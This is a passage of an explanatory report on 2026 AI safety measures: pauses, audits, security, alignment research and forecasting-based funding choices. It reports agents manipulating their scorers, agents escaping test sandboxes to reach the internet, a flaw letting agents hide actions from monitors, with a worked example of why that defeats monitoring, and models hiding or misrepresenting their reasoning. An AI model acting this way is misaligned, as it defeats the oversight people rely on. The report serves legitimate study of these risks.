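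| 5 August | Meta | One company | Meta announced it and blamed a misconfigured test |
| 18 September | Google | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed it after a newspaper's inquiry |

The Hugging Face attack caused little tangible damage, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. But the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) also tried to manipulate the system scoring them. If a model can do that, its test results may be too favourable. A developer therefore needs to isolate the test from the internet and protect the scoring from the model, which takes time and engineers.

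Restricted access means giving a powerful model only to vetted users, or only for certain purposes. It limits what outsiders can do with the model, but not what the model does during the developer's own tests, where the 2026 break-ins happened. It also makes a company lose ground to competitors. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic had good reason to be careful, since Mythos had found security flaws that people had missed for years, in one case for 27. The benefit of restricting access is harder to measure than the lost lead, because there is no record of what attackers would have done with the model.

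Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, then monitor users in case that fails. Removing a dangerous skill from the model altogether, called *unlearning*, would be better, but Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this had "remained elusive technically" and might damage useful abilities too.

Security protects a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The number of repairs is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws remain. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd thinks companies probably can't keep out a determined government yet. He still puts security among his priorities because with better protection, fewer people can steal a model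 and the theft takes longer.

### Incident reports and outside audits

Incident reporting can help people well beyond the company that reports. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI found while testing its defences that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February without knowing that it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the risk.

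Reports of what the models themselves have done are less dependable. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) indicates roughly how much OpenAI and Anthropic are still investigating. A high count may partly reflect a more thorough search, so it is a poor measure of danger. Disclosure also still depends largely on companies' willingness to look for incidents and publish what they find, and Google published its disclosure four months after the break-ins.

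Outside auditors can find faults that a developer has missed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

A hypothetical example shows why such a flaw is serious. Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each harmful action, independent of the others, and an agent needs to take 20 such actions to do real damage. The chance that the monitor misses all 20 is about 1%. If the agent can hide all 20 with a single trick, that chance rises to 100%. A monitor's average performance is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against a system that has found such a trick.

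OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their review is therefore good evidence that auditors can find serious faults, but not that OpenAI has repaired them.

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In September, several large AI companies signed a White House accord that recommends similar steps. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could examine the training process as well as the finished model, and publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. The arrangement is too new for anyone to judge how well it works.

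### Training pauses

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their isolated environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

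OpenAI's training pause is the best evidence from 2026 that a short pause can lead to specific repairs. The company could have looked for the same flaws without pausing, but its models would have kept training behind faulty barriers during the search. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, though it has given no figure that outsiders can check.

Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time.

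Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up half the lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, instead asked how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. A model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, estimates two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

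A six-week delay to one training run can cost a company six weeks of sales but delay a dangerous system by less than six weeks. Researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the model they eventually train can be better than the one they postponed. The safety benefit depends on how much extra time people have before a dangerous system exists.

Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. He projects that this wait, if it applied the whole time AI was taking over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60–90 days, which Lifland's group estimates would delay the same milestones by about two months and three and a half to five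 months, respectively.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model and holds back the AI help that speeds up research. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. Lifland warns that his projections are highly uncertain, and he generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

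Outsiders cannot easily verify Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But its share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, before Amodei announced it, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone the work. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because funds that track share indexes had to buy the stock that day.

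A training pause, like a lockdown before a vaccine, is most useful if people use the time to develop something that will still protect them when it ends. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He would use the time to improve operations, alignment and testing, and to study how models work internally. Repairs to a network can take days, but some of the research may take years.

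### Solutions still in research

Reliably aligning systems more capable than people is still a research problem. Current methods already make models refuse many harmful requests, and Zvi, a frequent critic of Anthropic, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that careful operation will be enough for a *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than any person. Aligning such a system is difficult because people train models by judging their work, and cannot reliably judge work they do not understand.

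Shah and colleagues propose using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. They consider the approach exploratory and leave the new risks of superintelligence to future research. The method partly works on current models, but it is still only a claim that improved versions will work on much stronger ones.

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers hope it will reveal whether a model is deceiving people, but Amodei acknowledges that current methods are limited. Certifying a model is much harder than finding one suspicious feature, because researchers have to show that the model has no hidden dangerous goals.

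Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites unnamed sources who say that some unreleased models show signs of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading explanations. This evidence is second-hand, but if it is right, an easy check is becoming less reliable before interpretability is ready to replace it.

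**Hardware that verifies agreements.** Countries or companies that agreed to slow down would want proof that the others were complying, and Todd argues that a pause won't be practical without it. He also says that engineers could design chips that people can switch off remotely, but that nobody can yet track or quickly shut down all the computers an escaped system might use. After a successful demonstration, manufacturers would still have to build the chips and data centres would have to install them. This would probably take years, so governments would have to agree on the design before they needed it.

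**Automated alignment research.** AI systems could do much of the alignment research themselves. Todd thinks this may be the only way for the research to keep up if AI progress accelerates, and Shah and colleagues also expect AI to take on more safety work. The evidence that AI can do this work is recent, and developers have promised quick progress on alignment before.

### The record of promises

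In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Saunders, who worked on the team, later wrote that controlling systems smarter than their makers raises problems "which we don't currently know how to solve".

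The end of the team is weak evidence that the problem has no solution. It is better evidence about how quickly solutions arrive, which depends on whether the people who promise the work keep funding it. The announcement also did not define success in a way outsiders could check, so when the four years end in July 2027, people could still disagree about whether anyone has solved the "core" problems.

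OpenAI no longer writes as though alignment will be enough. In an essay of 30 November 2026, it proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and these limits could change as confidence in alignment grows. It added that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

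Anthropic reported more encouraging results in August 2026, from a study in which automated researchers mitigated all ten targeted failures. This shows that AI systems can do some useful alignment work, but ten successes are weak evidence that the method is reliable. A method that worked only three times in four would still succeed all ten times in about 6% of such studies. The mitigations may also have reduced the failures without eliminating them.

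A larger limit is that the failures were already known. The most dangerous failures may be ones that nobody has noticed or that a model conceals, and success on known failures is weak evidence of how well automated researchers would find these. People also need to be able to trust the systems that do the research. If those systems are misaligned in a way that the tests miss, they could pass the misalignment on to the next generation.

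### How alignment work can backfire

Alignment research can increase risk as well as reduce it. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe four ways this could happen:

- **It speeds up capabilities.** A method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful, which can attract investment and speed up the development of stronger models.
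- **It makes people feel too safe.** They may then skip other precautions, a form of displacement.
- **It makes a dangerous system profitable.** A developer may release a system that is safe enough for its own purposes but still too risky for everyone else.
- **It helps the wrong people.** A system that faithfully obeys its developer is more dangerous if the developer wants to do harm.

Guest and colleagues call the problem of profitable but dangerous systems the "dangerous valley". In a hypothetical example, releasing a system would earn its developer $10 million and bring society $40 million in all, but an accident would cost society $1 billion, of which the developer would pay $50 million.

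The developer gains from releasing the system if the chance of an accident is below 20% (10/50), but society gains only if it is below 4% (40/1,000). If alignment work lowers the risk from 30% to 10%, the developer releases the system, and society's expected loss from an accident is $100 million, compared with a benefit of $40 million. Society would have been better off without that alignment work, unless it led to further improvements. If the work lowers the risk to 2%, both the developer and society gain.

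A regulator could close this gap by refusing a licence to any system above society's limit, which is one of the remedies Guest and colleagues recommend. Courts could also narrow it by awarding damages. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that people have begun to sue AI companies over loss of control. If damages raised the developer's share of the accident cost from $50 million to $200 million, the developer would release the system only if the risk was below 5%.

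Guest and colleagues still consider alignment research extremely valuable, and expect that governments and donors can manage these problems. They advise public funders to choose work that reduces risk more than it increases usefulness, because companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. A public grant for work a company would have done anyway mostly frees the company's money for something else.

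### Alignment, regulation or a slowdown first

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach favours measures that a company can put in place quickly. Shah and colleagues thought that very capable AI might arrive by 2030, and doubted that methods which might eventually offer stronger guarantees would be ready in time. Under their plan, developers train models to be aligned, then add monitoring and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider in case the training has failed. The plan relies on capabilities growing without large sudden jumps, so that developers can find mistakes while they are still small. If a new model were far stronger than the last, tests on earlier models would give much less protection.

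Others put alignment research first because developers will use aligned systems to build the next generation. Todd ranks research on alignment and control first, and describes losing control of a powerful system as a mistake people can make only once. He also thinks the research is neglected, with a few thousand people working full-time on all his priorities, compared with more than 100,000 working to speed AI up. But his other priorities include several interventions available now, such as independent tests, better security and emergency plans. He prefers actions that would help under many views of the future.

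Amodei supports regulation and slower AI development alongside research. He wants American law to require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. He rejects a complete pause because he believes that AI can be built safely, that its benefits are large and that authoritarian governments must not build it first.

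Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. He doubts anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown by them alone cannot gain enough time if he is right. A domestic slowdown may be enough if Amodei is right that careful work can make the risk very small much sooner.

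They also disagree about what a regulator should measure. Amodei would block models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI has proposed a similar rule, with thresholds based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easier to measure than danger, but a model with a given score could be well or badly aligned. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because experts cannot yet assess risk well enough to avoid disputes over each model. A cap would avoid those disputes but slow harmless work.

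These positions differ less on which safety measures to use now. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory tests and embedded evaluators, and Todd also recommends independent testing. Outside checks remain useful whichever promised solution arrives, because people will need them to find out whether it works. They also require giving up much less than a long pause would. A regulator could begin by letting auditors verify that a company has fixed the faults they reported.

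## Choosing AI safety work when the date of danger is uncertain

Malaria and hepatitis C were already killing people when planners had to choose between measures against them. The catastrophes that AI safety researchers worry about have not happened, so the dates of both the danger and the solution are uncertain. Which comes first matters most, because a method for aligning very capable AI systems can prevent a catastrophe only if people have it in time.

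### A model with two rates

Suppose a catastrophe arrives at a constant rate μ, a solution arrives at a constant rate λ, and neither affects the other. In any short period, the chance that one of them arrives is proportional to μ + λ, and the catastrophe accounts for μ of that. This share stays the same however long the wait lasts, so:

Chance that the catastrophe comes first = μ / (μ + λ)

If both rates are 5% a year, the chance is 50%. Either halving μ to 2.5% or doubling λ to 10% lowers it to 33%.

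A funder can therefore compare measures that reduce danger now with research that hastens the solution, based on how many percentage points each would take off the risk. Suppose a grant could pay for either security and testing that cut μ by 20% or research that raised λ by 30%. Security and testing would lower the risk from 50% to 44.4%, and research would lower it to 43.5%, so research is slightly better. Funding both would lower it to 38%.

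The comparison changes if the solution may be impossible. If there is a 20% chance that it can't work, as in the invented disease example, the risk of a catastrophe within 30 years is 54%. Halving the catastrophe rate μ lowers this to 34%, but doubling the discovery rate λ lowers it only to 42%, because faster research doesn't help if no solution exists.

A measure that reduces danger also has to last. If new rules halve μ for two years and then lapse, the original 50% risk falls only to 48%.

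### Where the model fails

Faster AI progress may speed up both the danger and the solution, since AI systems can help with alignment research as well as with building stronger models. If it doubles both the rate at which the danger arrives (μ) and the rate at which the solution arrives (λ), the risk stays at 50% and the outcome is settled sooner. If it doubles μ but raises λ by only half, the risk rises to 57%. A slowdown may likewise delay both. If it halves μ and reduces λ by a quarter, the risk falls to 40%, rather than the 33% it would reach if λ stayed the same.

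METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress is the best evidence on how AI affects the speed of AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the increase.

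Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Alignment research is often hard to check. METR's result is therefore better evidence that μ is rising than that λ is rising with it.

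The rates are unlikely to stay constant. The danger may be small until AI systems reach a certain level of ability and then become large within months. A project that finishes after that point may be useless, so a funder has to consider when each project will produce results.

### When work is worth most

The philosopher Toby Ord considered this question in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

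Ord's argument for working later is that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that another risk mattered more, that the approach was wrong, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Later tools might also have made the work easier. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done closer to the danger.

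Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. A field's direction is easier to change before it has trained hundreds of specialists. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord thought one early hour spent on it could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to proceed in stages, each depending on the one before. Ord was least sure how much this need for stages mattered, since the business examples he knew of involved only a couple of years.

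Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, and leaving most specific research until later. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was real and to make the field credible. A reader replied that early research also teaches people things they could not learn by planning.

This advice depended on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. If the danger is two years away, putting off the research leaves hardly any time to do it better, and new recruits may still be in training when the danger arrives.

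### Long-term research despite short timelines

A short forum post, *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, argues that some researchers should choose long projects even if they expect a catastrophe soon. It assumes that nothing can reduce the near-term risk, so short projects would do no good if the danger came soon. A researcher should therefore choose the project that would help most if the danger came late. The chance of the danger coming late affects how much good that project is likely to do, but not which project is best.

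The argument is valid, but its conclusion holds only if the assumption is almost exactly true. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the danger comes within five years, and a long project would cut the risk by 10 percentage points only if the danger comes later. The long project's expected benefit is 1 point. A short project that cut the risk in the early case by just over 1.1 points would have a larger expected benefit.

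The post's author does not hold the assumption and favours funding a variety of projects. As one reader objected, people have tried too few near-term approaches to be confident that none can work. OpenAI's repairs during its 11-day pause are also some evidence against the assumption, although nobody knows how much they reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

Dickens, whom the research group Rethink Priorities commissioned to look for neglected projects, worries more about work that will finish too late. According to the summary of his review, much AI safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, while forecasts put the chance of it arriving within 5–10 years at 25–75%. Ideally, he writes, researchers would spend 10–20 years developing AI policy before campaigning for what they agreed on, but by then it would probably be too late. He recommends talking to policymakers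 and drafting laws now.

Dickens bases his case partly on the claim that work to get safety ideas adopted is neglected. A quick estimate in the summary puts funding for this work at less than 10% of funding for research. The estimate is only a rough guide, since Dickens spent three months on the review and has no background in policy. Campaigning can also fail to produce results in time. Dickens counts California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that passed the legislature but was vetoed, as a near win, but it provides no protection until a later bill succeeds.

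Safety research can be useful even if dangerous AI could arrive before the research is due to finish. A fifteen-year programme may produce a useful test in its third year, and a slowdown in AI development may give it time to finish. A funder should therefore ask what a long project will have produced after two, five and ten years.

### Buying time

Joe Carlsmith explains the value of extra time in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He compares a developer's *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI systems it has built, with its *safety range*, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier within the safety range. Safety research extends the range, better risk assessment shows where it ends, and restraint keeps developers from going beyond it in the meantime.

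Carlsmith also suggests aiming for *waystations*, intermediate states that would make the rest of the way much easier. One is a global pause on developing more powerful AI. Another is safe access to AI systems that can do alignment research but fall well short of superintelligence. A third is enhanced human ability, for example through detailed computer emulations of human brains. By his account, leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, favour a global pause followed by human enhancement.

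The two-rate model can include a waystation, such as an international agreement that lowers the risk while research continues. Suppose the rate of catastrophe (μ) and the rate of solution (λ) are both 5% a year, and an agreement arrives at a rate of 10% a year and then cuts μ to 1%. There is a 25% chance that the catastrophe comes before both the agreement and the solution. There is a 50% chance that the agreement comes first, and then a one in six chance that the catastrophe comes before the solution. The agreement solves no technical problem, but the total risk is 33%, the same as if research were twice as fast and there were no agreement.

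As with a training pause, the benefit depends on how people use the time. Carlsmith stresses that they would still need a plan for getting from the waystation to a lasting solution. If alignment research stopped during the agreement, λ would fall to zero and the catastrophe would only be delayed.

Dickens acknowledges that slowing down could also delay medical advances and allow other disasters that AI might have prevented. He thinks the risk of extinction easily outweighs these drawbacks, but accepts that this depends on valuing future generations nearly as much as people alive today. A slowdown could also hold back careful developers while reckless ones continue, so he prefers global agreements to national rules.

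### Forecasts in 2026

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, expects very capable AI soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

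METR's report was the group's largest single reason for expecting such systems sooner. If progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of AI having this effect by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model. But METR was very unsure of the 80%, and would not have been surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast overall. At the same 80% share, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.24 times as fast.

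In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He still thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no real chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. It defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the chance of agreement at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records on other questions, had a median of 2047.

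The institute's survey ended in May, six months before METR's report, and its forecasts did not assume that development would go as fast as possible. Part of the gap therefore comes from asking different questions, but most of it is real disagreement.

Recent results favour the forecasters who expected faster progress. The institute also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But doing well over 18 months is only moderate evidence of skill at forecasting AGI,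 and AI could keep improving on tests while still lacking some essential ability.

Forecasts of rapid AI progress also change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in August his colleague Brendan Halstead still gave a 20% chance that even this milestone would arrive after January 2035.

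### A two-year and a fifteen-year project

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two hypothetical projects, both starting in January 2027. A two-year project to improve testing and security would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and a fifteen-year research project would cut it by 2 points. Each project would reduce the risk only if it finished before the danger arrived.

In the table, the date of danger is when AI that can do all white-collar work, or AGI, arrives. This is a simplification, since such systems might be safe and weaker ones might be dangerous. The fast forecast starts with a 50% chance of arrival before 2028, the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range, and rises to an assumed 70% by the end of 2028 and 95% by the end of 2041. The slow forecast starts with an assumed 3% chance by the end of 2028, then follows the institute's median expert to about 25% by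 the end of 2041, which accounts for the chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

| Forecast | Two-year project finishes in time | Fifteen-year project finishes in time | Risk cut by two-year project | Risk cut by fifteen-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 5% | 0.30 points | 0.10 points |
| Equal weight on each | 64% | 40% | 0.64 points | 0.80 points |
| Slow | 97% | 75% | 0.97 points | 1.50 points |

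The two-year project is three times as good as the fifteen-year one under the fast forecast, but the fifteen-year project is about one and a half times as good under the slow forecast. A funder who gives the fast forecast more than about 73% weight should choose the two-year project. This threshold depends on the invented benefits. If the fifteen-year project cut the risk by more than 6 points, it would be better even under the fast forecast.

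If a slowdown delayed the danger by two years under the fast forecast, the two-year project would always finish in time, and its benefit would rise from 0.30 points to 1 point, but the fifteen-year project would gain very little. People who expect danger soon therefore have good reason to combine a slowdown with work that can finish during it.

Ord's argument adds the option of saving the money. If the slow forecast is right, a project designed in 2027 may address the wrong problem, and a test built for today's models may be obsolete by 2050. If so, saving the money or training researchers could be better than funding either project.

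### What an unsure funder should do

A funder who is unsure which forecast is right should calculate each project's benefit under both and average the benefits. Averaging the dates instead gives the wrong answer. The midpoint between 2028 and 2050 is 2039, and only the two-year project would be finished by then. A funder who planned for 2039 would therefore choose the two-year project, although the fifteen-year project has the larger expected benefit when both forecasts get equal weight.

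Given the recent record, the fast forecast probably deserves at least as much weight as the slow one, but not all of it. Zvi similarly argues that a plan is bad if it would take too long for crucial events in 2027, and also bad if it would fail were those events to come later. A funder with enough money for several projects should therefore fund both kinds, moving money between them until an extra dollar would do equal good in either.

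Short projects should usually start first. Under the slow forecast, starting the fifteen-year project a year later reduces its benefit only from 1.50 points to about 1.46. Under the fast forecast, delaying the two-year project by a year may mean that it never helps. However, a long project should start first if only one team can do it and that team would break up without funding this year.

The funder can also learn a lot from what happens in 2027. If the funder began by giving each forecast equal weight and no AI able to do all white-collar work had appeared by January 2028, its weight on the fast forecast should fall to about a third. That would be a good time to move money towards longer projects. But if companies or governments had slowed development during the year, the lack of such an AI would be much weaker evidence against the fast forecast, which was based on nobody slowing down.
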